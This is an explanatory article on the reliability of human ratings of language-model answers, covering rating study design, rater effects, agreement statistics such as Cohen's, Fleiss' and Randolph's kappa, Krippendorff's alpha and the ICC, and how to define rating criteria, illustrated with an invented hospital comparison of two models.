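# Reliability of human ratings of language-model answers: rating scales, checklists, rater training and agreement

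## What a human rating measures

In human rating, people test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by reading their answers and scoring each one for a quality such as accuracy or clarity. Researchers rely on people because an open question has many good answers. Older automatic measures count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can score badly. Researchers still treat human evaluation as the gold standard for longer texts, according to *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

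A rating measures something that nobody can observe directly. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to measuring ideology or democracy. Social scientists who study those things first have to define the concept, then choose observable signs of it, then check that the resulting numbers measure the concept they defined.

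### The steps of a rating study

In an invented example, a hospital team wants to know which of two language models, Model A or Model B, gives patients more accurate answers. The team will ask both models the same questions, and three raters, Ines, Jonas and Karim, will score every answer for accuracy from 1 to 5.

The team starts by choosing questions, which limits what the result can cover. Four questions about medicines reveal little about how the models handle questions about a rash. Wallach and colleagues advise researchers to specify the whole population of cases they care about and then decide how to sample from it. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), which studied how models interpret interview passages, chose its 60 cases to vary in speaker, passage length and whether the sentences were complete.

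Next, the team asks both models the same questions in identical wording and leaves the answers unedited. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some researchers collect several answers to each. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, generated three answers to each of 100 questions, under three different settings of the model.

The team then sets the criteria and the rating options. A criterion is one quality that raters score, here accuracy, and the rating options are the scores they can give, here the numbers 1 to 5. Accuracy needs a definition because raters may not know whether to count an answer as accurate if every sentence is true but a vital warning is missing. The team decides that such an answer is not accurate, and writes an anchor for each option, which describes what the number means. A 5 means no errors and no missing warnings,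 a 3 means a flaw unlikely to cause harm, and a 1 means an error that could seriously hurt the patient. The definitions go into a guideline for the raters, ideally with examples and counterexamples.

Who should rate the answers depends on the criterion. To spot text that demeans social groups, Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, who know the linguistic patterns; members of the groups, who know the experience of being demeaned; and crowdworkers, who cost least but may need more training. The hospital team faces a similar choice between pharmacists, doctors and members of the public. Whoever they are, the raters practise on a few answers and compare their scores, and a small pilot study shows where the guideline is ambiguous.

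During rating, the team hides which model wrote each answer and shuffles the order. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), for example, three raters scored work that people had done with AI models, without knowing which model each person had used. Ines, Jonas and Karim each rate every answer. Larger studies usually divide the work. In the interview study, three of the four trained raters scored each of the 60 outputs, or 45 per rater.

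The team then checks how well the raters agree, usually with a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. If agreement is poor, the team revises the guideline or the training. Finally, it combines the scores. Some teams take a majority vote or settle disagreements by discussion, while the hospital team averages the scores.

| Patient's question | Model A: Ines, Jonas, Karim | Model B: Ines, Jonas, Karim |
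|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen while I am on warfarin? | 4, 4, 3 | 5, 5, 5 |
| How long will I be contagious with flu? | 5, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3 |
| I missed a dose of my blood pressure tablet. What now? | 4, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 4 |
| Can I stop my antibiotics once I feel better? | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 5, 3 |
| Mean of all twelve ratings | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Model B leads by two thirds of a point. With only four questions, that lead could easily be luck, and a real study would need far more, but the small table is enough to show what goes into the scores.

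### What goes into a score

Model A's answer about flu got a 5 from Ines and a 3 from Karim. They read the same text under the same guideline, so at least part of the difference comes from the raters. A simple way to write this down is:

rating = quality of the answer + habit of the rater + chance

Karim tends to rate severely. His mean over all eight answers is 3.25, while Ines and Jonas both average 4.25. Researchers call a systematic habit like this a rater effect. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that two models of identical quality can receive different ratings just because one rater is harsher. They also examined real scores that 15 trained raters gave to news summaries on a 7-point scale, and found that some raters were consistently lenient and others mostly severe.

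In the hospital's study, Karim's severity has little effect on the comparison because he rated both models and lowered both scores. If the team had saved time by giving all of Model A's answers to Ines and all of Model B's to Karim, Model A would have won, 4.00 to 3.75, even though all three raters scored Model B higher on average.

The chance part of a rating is whatever would change if the same person rated the same answer again. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when asked again after a short interval. Those were ratings of taste, so ratings of medical accuracy may well change less often. The paper also cites evidence that people's ratings are most consistent at the extremes of a scale and least consistent in the middle. This makes it harder to compare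 two decent models, since most of their answers will land in the middle.

Psychometricians, who study the design of tests, have a more exact version of the equation. It starts from the fact that a rater picks one of a few ordered options and cannot write down an arbitrary quantity. For the choice between a 4 and a 3, the many-facet Rasch model reads:

log(probability of a 4 ÷ probability of a 3) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold between 3 and 4

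A better answer raises the odds of the 4, and a harsher rater or a stricter criterion lowers them. Because all four terms are on one scale, a statistician can estimate Karim's severity and subtract it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used this statistical model to study language models as raters of hate speech, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used it on the news summaries. The method needs overlap between raters. If Ines had seen only Model A's answers and Karim only Model B's, no calculation could show whether low scores for Model B came from a harsh rater or a bad model.

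### Reliability, validity and reproducibility

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated with other raters or at another time. Validity is how well it measures what its users want to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random errors, which scatter results, to low reliability, and systematic errors, which push results in one direction, to low validity. In rating studies, however, systematic errors can also lower reliability. Karim's severity is systematic, and he would probably repeat it next month, but it makes him disagree with his colleagues and so lowers the panel's reliability.

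A measurement can be very reliable and still be wrong. For example, Model B's answer in the first row of the table might have told the patient, in calm and well-organised prose, that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. That advice is wrong because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the answer would deserve a 1 under the guideline. All three raters gave it a 5, and they would probably do so again. Changing those three ratings to 1 would lower Model B's mean from 4.25 to 3.25 and put Model A ahead. A check on agreement would not have found the mistake, since this is the only answer in the table on which the raters agree completely. Averaging over a larger panel would reduce random error but would not remove a mistake that the raters share.

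According to Elangovan and colleagues, such cases are to be expected because people tend to mistake easy-to-read text for true text, and language models write very readable text. Published medical research also runs this risk. Of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, 9 had used scales of raters' impressions to judge factual correctness or completeness.

Raters can also be consistent about the wrong quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and a third practical. The first rater will give the same scores week after week, so repeating the test would not reveal this difference in interpretation. Researchers would have to find out how each rater understands the word.

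Raters can agree well even when the rating options do not work as an ordered scale. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments on ten items, most with five ordered options. The models agreed well with one another on the item about violence, but a Rasch analysis showed that its five options did not work as five ascending steps. Because the raters were models, the result does not transfer directly to people, but people can also agree on ratings that do not measure properly.

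Evidence that ratings are valid must come from outside the ratings. The hospital team could ask a colleague whether its definition of accuracy leaves out anything important, or have a pharmacist check a sample of answers line by line against clinical guidance and see whether the scores match the pharmacist's findings. Wallach and colleagues add that such evidence holds for one purpose and setting, so a scale that worked for drug questions needs new checks before anyone uses it for mental health questions.

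Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, takes her definitions of repeatability and reproducibility from metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is how close the results are when the conditions stay the same, and reproducibility is how close they are when conditions change, such as the place, the people or the equipment. In her example, seven weighings of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum gave values between 87.2 and 92 grams. Much of the spread can be explained because the conditions were recorded. The museum cleaned the ring in 1991, removing dirt and corrosion, and later weighings used different scales.

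More conditions can change when a rating study is repeated than when an object is weighed again, and the results can change too. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when laboratories reran published studies as closely as they could. In one study, five raters judged the readability of questions and answers about children's stories on a scale from 1 to 5. With new raters, the main system's mean score fell from 4.71 to 3.85. Scores for the other two sets of texts also fell, but the order of the three stayed the same. In another study, two raters marked whether definitions of scientific terms contained errors. The share of definitions in which both raters saw an error rose from 16% to 57% for one system and from 33% to 51% for the second, but fell from 67% to 54% for the third. The system with the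 lowest share in the original study therefore had the highest in the repeat.

"Reproducible" can describe a score or a conclusion. The story study's scores did not reproduce, but its conclusion did. Much the same would happen at the hospital if it replaced Ines and Jonas with two more people like Karim. In the study of definitions, neither the scores nor the conclusion reproduced.

### What people use the ratings for

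The hospital team uses its ratings to choose between models, which is the most familiar use of ratings. An error in the ratings can lead the team to choose the wrong model. For example, if nobody notices the problem with the warfarin answer, the hospital adopts the model that gave it.

Developers also use human judgments as training data, most often in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a procedure in which people rank several outputs of a model, and developers combine the rankings where more than one person ranked the same output. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods learn from the same human preferences without a reward model.

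This procedure does not separate the quality of an answer from the habits of the people who judged it. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much ratings depend on the pool of raters by removing the most inconsistent raters from existing feedback data. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This does not prove that the new verdicts are right, but a developer who trains on the old ones is partly training on the effects of who happened to be recruited.

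Training a reward model on human ratings may also amplify their biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined data used to train several reward models. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. In a separate test with pairs rewritten to differ mainly in format, preference models chose the list 89.5% of the time. The gap between these percentages overstates the amplification, because they come from different sets of answers and people liked lists in the rewritten pairs too. A fairer comparison uses the same rewritten pairs for both people and models, and covers five features, including length, jargon and vagueness. These features had a weak negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12 on average) and a clearly positive one with the reward models' preferences (+0.36). *Skywork-Reward-V2*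 (2025) reported that reward models improved substantially when the preference data had been verified and followed clear protocols.

The last major use of human ratings is to test LLM judges, which are language models that rate language-model answers. Judges are cheap and fast and can be very consistent, but consistency alone doesn't show that they agree with human raters. Tiwari had two small, older models score 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect match.

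Human ratings can also expose subtler faults in a judge. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge scored work done with GPT models 0.33 points above the human raters on average and work done with Claude models 0.16 points above them, so it may have favoured the GPT family. This comparison is valid only if the human raters did not favour a family themselves, so it mattered that they did not know which model had been used.

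In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared ratings by 11 language models with human ratings in 20 datasets. The match varied so much between tasks that they recommend checking a model against human ratings for the particular task before using it as a judge. They also warn that people and judges may agree because they share a bias. Chehbouni and colleagues add that a high correlation with human ratings supports a judge only if the human ratings are valid, which researchers often assume. Suppose the hospital team tests two judges on its table. One gives Model B's answer a 1 because of the error about warfarin, and the other gives it a 5 for its smooth prose. The second judge matches the ratings from Ines, Jonas and Karim exactly, while the first differs from them by four points, the most the scale allows, even though it caught the error.

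## How agreement between raters is calculated

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's scores for the same answers match, and intra-rater agreement is how closely one person's scores match on two occasions. A rater who can't reproduce their own scores is unlikely to match anyone else's. To measure intra-rater agreement, a team gives a rater some of the same answers again, ideally after enough time for the rater to forget them.

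The same statistics work for both comparisons. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of Bland's medical statistics textbook, applies one of them to answers from 94 schoolchildren who were asked whether they had ever smoked, once in a questionnaire and once in an interview. Eighty-six gave the same answer both times.

A team also has to decide what kind of agreement it wants. According to Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, part of the manual for a Rasch analysis program, there is no generally agreed definition of inter-rater reliability. Some researchers want raters to act like machines, giving identical scores to identical answers, while others treat them as independent experts and expect their scores to vary. Most of the statistics below suit the first aim better.

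### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the number of answers to which two raters gave the same rating, divided by the number of answers they both rated. It is easy to understand but can make careless rating look good. In a made-up example from Bland, observer A says "no" to 80 of 100 cases. Observer B, who judges each case, and observer C, who says "no" every time, each agree with A on 80 cases.

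Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced kappa to deal with this problem:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each chose every option as often as they actually did, but independently of the other. For each option, the share of cases in which one rater chose it is multiplied by the share in which the other did, and the results are added. Observers A and B each said "yes" to 20% of cases and "no" to 80%, so their chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Their kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Observer C's kappa with A is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce.

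Kappa depends heavily on how often raters use each option. Suppose two pharmacists label 100 answers as safe or unsafe. They agree on 90 and disagree on ten, and each pharmacist calls five of those ten unsafe. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Mostly safe answers | Evenly mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 90 | 45 |
| Both say unsafe | 0 | 45 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
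| Only the second says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement (Cohen) | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the mostly safe answers, each pharmacist says "safe" 95 times out of 100, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so kappa is slightly below zero. With the evenly mixed answers, each says "safe" 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

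Randolph's kappa, which Justus Randolph proposed in 2005, uses a different idea of chance. It assumes that raters who guess pick every option equally often:

Randolph's kappa = (observed agreement − 1/number of options) ÷ (1 − 1/number of options)

With two options, chance agreement in Randolph's kappa is always 0.50, so both sets of answers give 0.80. For two raters, its formula is the same as that of the S coefficient. *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics (James, 2026), traces that coefficient to a 1954 paper by Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein. Researchers have reported Randolph's kappa for physicians' ratings of medical answers.

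The pharmacists gave the same verdict 90% of the time, and Randolph's 0.80 means that this is far more often than if they had chosen at random. Neither figure shows whether they agreed on which answers were unsafe. In the mostly safe set, at least one pharmacist flagged ten answers, but they never flagged the same one. In the mixed set, at least one flagged 55 answers, and both flagged 45 of them. If the hospital wants its raters to catch dangerous answers, it should worry about the −0.05.

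Even so, the Cohen's kappa of −0.05 depends on very few answers. If the pharmacists had agreed that five of the 90 answers they both rated were unsafe, with everything else unchanged, kappa would have been 0.44.

### Is kappa unfair when one option is rare?

Some statisticians regard a low kappa alongside high percent agreement as a paradox. Bland gives a simple model of how it arises. If a share *p* of the answers is truly unsafe, and each rater is right with probability *q* whatever the answer, then:

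kappa = p(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

For two raters who are each right 95% of the time, kappa is 0.81 if half the answers are unsafe, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. The raters are equally accurate in all three cases, so a reader who compares kappas from studies with different shares of unsafe answers may mistake that difference for a difference in rater accuracy.

The drop occurs partly because these raters' warnings are less dependable than they would be in an evenly mixed set. When 5% of answers are unsafe, the raters flag as many safe answers as unsafe ones, so half their warnings are false alarms.

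Randolph's kappa avoids the drop, but unused options inflate it. Suppose two raters agree on half the answers and only ever choose 4 or 5. Randolph's kappa would be 0 on a scale with just those two options but 0.38 on a five-point scale, because the formula assumes that guessing raters would also pick 1, 2 and 3. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when one option dominates. For the mostly safe answers, it is 0.89.

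A team could therefore report −0.05, 0.80 or 0.89 for the same hundred pairs of verdicts. It should choose its statistic before seeing the results and publish the counts so that readers can calculate all three. A team can include extra unsafe answers to test its raters more thoroughly, but Bland warns that kappa will then be higher than it would be for a typical sample.

### More raters and missing ratings

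Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger panels in 1971, in *Measuring Nominal Scale Agreement among Many Raters*. Fleiss' kappa starts by finding, for each answer, the share of all possible pairs of raters who agree:

agreement on one answer = sum over options of n(n − 1) ÷ [m(m − 1)]

Here *m* is the number of raters and *n* is how many of them chose a given option. If four of five clinicians call an answer safe and one calls it unsafe, agreement is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.6, because six of the ten possible pairs of raters agree. The average over all answers is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each option's overall share of the ratings. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

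Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among five clinicians. The clinicians rated 252 answers from six chatbots to 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Kappa for safety was 0.854, although a majority of the panel judged only 30 answers potentially unsafe. Kappa can be high even when raters seldom choose one of the options, provided they choose it for the same answers.

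Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from everyone's ratings pooled together, while Cohen's kappa uses how often each rater chose each option, so the two can differ slightly even for two raters. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, compares several definitions of chance agreement and finds that they can lead to different conclusions. It recommends testing whether the raters use each option at the same rate before calculating kappa, which would pick up a difference such as one pharmacist flagging 30 answers and the other flagging ten.

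Fleiss' kappa also needs the same number of ratings for every answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, can handle gaps. It works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

With alpha, a team can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 5 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 5 against a 4. An ordinal version bases the distance on how the ratings are spread across the ordered options. This flexibility makes alpha useful in large studies where each person rates only part of the material, but a paper has to name the version it used. Rare options still affect alpha, which is also about −0.05 for the mostly safe answers.

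### Ordered options

Ordinary kappa treats a 5 against a 4 as just as bad as a 5 against a 1. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed partial credit for near misses. The common quadratic version squares the distance between the two ratings:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − average squared difference observed ÷ average squared difference expected by chance

In the hospital's table, Karim scored one point lower than Ines on six of the eight answers, two points lower on one, and the same on one. Their average squared difference is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The average squared difference expected by chance is 2.125, calculated by comparing each of Ines's eight scores with each of Karim's. Their weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1.25 ÷ 2.125 = 0.41, while their unweighted kappa is −0.08.

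Some studies count ratings as matching if they are no more than one point apart. By that standard, Ines and Karim agree on seven of the eight answers. But on a short scale, ratings often match this closely by chance. Two people choosing at random among five options will be within a point of each other 52% of the time. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), in which people rated AI systems on a 5-point scale, reports the share within one point along with exact agreement and several statistics that correct for chance, which is better than reporting that share alone.

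A correlation shows whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, but it ignores a constant gap between them, so it does not measure agreement either. Ines and Karim's scores have a high correlation, 0.80, even though they gave the same score only once in eight attempts. For this reason, James treats correlations as measures of association and not of reliability in the strict sense.

A t-test is an even worse choice because it compares only averages. Ines and Jonas both average 4.25, so a t-test shows no difference between them, even though they gave different scores to half the answers and their scores have a correlation of just 0.22. Ines and Karim's scores move together much more closely, but a t-test shows a clear difference between them (p ≈ 0.001), so a researcher who used it to check agreement would reject this pair and accept Ines and Jonas.

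The mistake also appears in published advice. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 142 studies, lists t-tests among the common ways to calculate agreement between raters, although its table of statistical methods correctly describes the t-test as a comparison of two groups' means. The review counted 17 studies that used t-tests, five that used Cohen's kappa and three that used the ICC. Most of those t-tests may well have compared models with people, which is a proper use.

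### The intraclass correlation coefficient

The ICC is for numerical scores. It measures how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variation between answers ÷ (variation between answers + variation between raters + leftover variation)

For the hospital's 24 ratings, an analysis of variance splits the total variance of 0.80 into 0.26 from differences between answers, 0.30 from differences between raters and 0.24 from everything else. The ICC is the share from differences between answers, 0.26 ÷ 0.80, or 0.33. In this small table, ratings varied more by rater than by answer.

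The formula above measures absolute agreement and is known as ICC(2,1), in notation from a 1979 paper by Shrout and Fleiss. The "2" means that the raters are treated as a sample from a larger population, and the "1" means that the figure describes a single person's ratings. ICC(3,1) treats these particular raters as the only ones of interest and usually leaves out differences in their average severity. For the hospital, ICC(3,1) is 0.26 ÷ 0.50, or 0.52. A one-way version, ICC(1,1), is used when each answer gets a different set of raters.

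If all three raters score every answer and the hospital only wants to rank the models, it can reasonably ignore Karim's consistently harsher scoring and use ICC(3,1). It needs ICC(2,1) if it divides the answers among raters, or if the actual scores matter, as in a rule that "4 or above is fit for patients". Papers sometimes fail to make this distinction clear. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) describes ICC(3,1) as measuring "absolute consistency", but ICC(3,1) would not fall if one rater always scored two points lower than the others.

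Like kappa, the ICC depends on the answers being rated as well as the raters. If the answers in the hospital's table had differed half as much in quality and the raters had behaved as before, ICC(2,1) would have dropped from 0.33 to about 0.11, because halving the differences cuts their variance to a quarter. Capable raters can therefore look unreliable when good models all produce similar answers. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, cite a 1973 proof that the ICC is equivalent to quadratic weighted kappa.

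### One rater or the average of several

Studies often average several people's scores, and an average is more reliable than one person's score because some of the individual errors cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts the gain for *k* raters:

averaged ICC = k × single-rater ICC ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × single-rater ICC]

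Yu and colleagues report a single-rater ICC of 0.552 for empathy. Putting five raters into the formula gives 2.76 ÷ 3.208 = 0.860, matching the paper's averaged ICC. For accuracy, the single-rater ICC was 0.647 and the averaged ICC was 0.902. The formula also gives the averaged ICC that panels of other sizes would have had.

| Number of raters averaged | Empathy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
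| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Most of the benefit comes early. Going from one rater to three adds 0.24 to the reliability of the empathy scores, and going from five to eight adds only 0.05. To find how many raters a target requires, turn the formula round:

raters needed = target × (1 − single-rater ICC) ÷ [single-rater ICC × (1 − target)]

For empathy, a target reliability of 0.75 requires three raters, 0.80 requires four and 0.90 requires eight. The clinicians agreed more on accuracy, so the same targets require two, three and five raters. A team can estimate the single-rater ICC in a small pilot study and use it to decide how many raters to recruit.

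These numbers apply to the score of a single answer. A team that only wants to compare models can often gain more by adding questions than by adding raters, because each model's score is an average over all the questions. The formula also assumes that new raters would resemble the old ones, and it does not account for mistakes that all the raters share, as with the warfarin answer.

Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on WordSim-353, which contains 353 word pairs that 13 people had each rated for similarity. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two sets agreed with an alpha of 0.574, and averages of 13 ratings agreed with an alpha of 0.940. With only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how alpha rose between those two values as more ratings were averaged.

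The recommended practice is to report reliability both for a single rater and for the average of all raters. The single-rater value shows how well the rating process works, and the averaged value shows how far to trust the scores the study uses. Reporting only the averaged value can hide much disagreement, because averaging over a large enough panel makes almost any rating process look reliable.

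He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users*, asked five medical experts to rate answers about laboratory tests. They reported ICCs of 0.567 to 0.633, which they state are averaged values, and concluded that agreement among the experts was high. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the ICC for one expert was about 0.21 to 0.26. The single-rater ICC for helpfulness was 0.22, well below the comparable 0.552 for empathy in the kidney study, although the averaged value of 0.588 could make the two panels seem to agree about equally well.

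Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes, but a team can estimate their reliability by repeating the ratings or by simulating repeats from existing ratings. In the kidney study, the kappa of 0.854 for safety measures agreement between individual clinicians. The study's verdicts came from a majority vote of the five clinicians, so their reliability is probably higher.

### Where the cut-offs come from

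Many papers describe kappa values using labels from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*: poor below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. They did not base them on evidence about how much agreement a study needs.

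In that example, two neurologists sorted the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or unlikely. They agreed on 64 patients, and kappa was 0.208. Landis and Koch then recalculated kappa from the same diagnoses. When they merged "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful", it rose to 0.408. When they counted any two neighbouring classes as agreement, it reached 0.596, at the top of the "moderate" band.

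Landis and Koch deliberately loosened the definition of agreement to find out which diagnoses the neurologists were confusing, and they published every step. A rating study that merges options and reports only the highest kappa misleads readers. Merging is reasonable if the study's conclusions also use the merged options. If the hospital compares models by their average on a 1-to-5 scale, agreement on "good" versus "bad" is little evidence that raters agree on the scores being averaged.

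Other cut-offs have similar problems. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* treats an alpha above 0.667 as acceptable, an alpha above 0.8 as high and an ICC above 0.75 as excellent. It then describes its alpha of 0.81 and ICC of 0.84 as "almost perfect", a label Landis and Koch wrote for kappa. Yu and colleagues treat an ICC of 0.75 as only acceptable, and they apply that cut-off to the average of five raters. Their single-rater figures for empathy and accuracy fall below it. Tam and colleagues advise teams to retrain raters and repeat the rating until they reach consensus, for example a Cohen's kappa of 0.7.

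No fixed threshold can account for the mix of answers. The two raters who were each right 95% of the time would pass a threshold of 0.7 if half the answers were unsafe, but fall well below it if 5% were. Bland points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. A hospital might accept modest agreement on tone but demand much more on dangerous drug advice.

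### Confidence intervals

Any agreement figure is an estimate from a limited number of answers. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, and for Cohen's kappa Bland uses this approximation:

kappa ± 1.96 × √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ number of answers] ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The interval runs from 0.68 to 0.92 for the pharmacists' evenly mixed answers and from −0.67 to 0.57 for the mostly safe answers. The lower end of the second interval makes little sense, because two raters who each flag five answers in 100 cannot have a kappa below −0.05. The formula is an approximation that works badly when an option is this rare. A common alternative is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws answers at random from the study, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa each time. The bootstrap still cannot make up for a sample in which the pharmacists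 never agreed that an answer was unsafe.

Small studies often have very wide confidence intervals. In a study by He and colleagues, the experts rated 35 model answers, and the interval for their averaged ICC on relevance ran from 0.290 to 0.758. The equivalent interval for a single expert is roughly 0.08 to 0.39. The hospital's eight answers give an ICC(3,1) of 0.52 with an interval of about 0.08 to 0.86, so the team has learned almost nothing about how reliable its raters are.

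A p-value usually tests only whether agreement is better than chance, which is a very low standard for trained people working from a shared guideline. Bland describes ten analysts who classified 40 statements from family discussions, with a kappa of 0.43 and a p-value below 0.001. The p-value shows that they were not classifying at random, but not whether a kappa of 0.43 is good enough.

The interval around an ICC also affects how many raters a team should plan for and whether it can tell that its raters meet a required minimum. With 252 answers, Yu and colleagues estimated the single-rater ICC for empathy fairly precisely, at 0.496 to 0.608, but the number of raters needed to reach 0.90 could still be anywhere from six to ten. For accuracy, the interval was 0.597 to 0.696, so a team that required a single-rater ICC of 0.6 could not be quite sure that its raters had met it.

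## Defining criteria and rating options

Raters sometimes disagree because they understand the criterion differently. To prevent this, a team has to define in writing what the criterion covers, how it differs from similar criteria, which options raters can choose, and what each option means.

Many papers don't show that anyone defined the criteria for raters. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count by Howcroft and colleagues of 478 uses of a criterion in human evaluations. In 279 cases the paper did not define the criterion, and in 98 it did not even name it. Some of those raters may have had good definitions that the papers left out, but a reader can't tell.

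### What a criterion covers

A criterion's name is a poor guide to its meaning. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found more than 27 criteria in papers about chatbots. It also found that nearly half of the "fluency" ratings were ratings of grammar or naturalness.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) defines fluency at several levels of detail. The simplest definition is only that fluency measures whether the text is fluent. Another mentions correct grammar and good writing, and a longer one adds repetition, unfamiliar phrases and missing parts of sentences. A rater using the longest definition should mark down a grammatical answer that keeps repeating itself, but could reasonably give the same answer full marks using the one that mentions only grammar and good writing.

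A definition should also specify what raters compare the answer with. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how a study was run, has researchers state whether a criterion concerns form or content and whether raters judge the answer relative to the input. At the hospital, raters can judge clarity from the answer alone, but they need the patient's question to judge relevance and medical knowledge or a reference text to judge accuracy.

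Health-care studies define their criteria in many ways. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged models' answers, in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*. By "reliability" they mean whether people can trust the answers, not whether raters agree. They sorted the criteria into six groups, and most studies used more than one.

| Criterion | What studies checked under this heading | Studies (of 71) |
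|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct facts, match with clinical guidelines, current knowledge, sound sources | 56 |
| Relevance | Fit with the question, fit with the person's situation, advice they can act on | 38 |
| Completeness | Essential points, sufficient information, detail | 37 |
| Clarity | Ease of understanding, logical structure | 27 |
| Safety | Possible harm, possible confusion, warnings | 18 |
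| Consistency | Same answer when asked again, no contradictions within an answer | 13 |

The studies defined their criteria less consistently than these groups suggest. Five studies gave no definitions. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others, so two papers could report the same usefulness score but have measured different things. Even the meaning of "accuracy" varied. Forty-five studies checked whether the facts were correct, but only four checked whether they were up to date.

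Raters need clear boundaries between criteria. A missing warning, for example, could count against accuracy, completeness or safety. If the guideline doesn't specify which, one rater will take points off accuracy, another off completeness, and a third off every criterion. Only one of the 71 studies explicitly rated whether answers gave suitable warnings.

### Writing an anchor for each option

Suppose a patient asks a model how much paracetamol an adult can take for a headache. The answer gives the dose as one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours, up to eight tablets in 24 hours. This is correct, but it leaves out that many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, so a patient who takes both could overdose and damage their liver.

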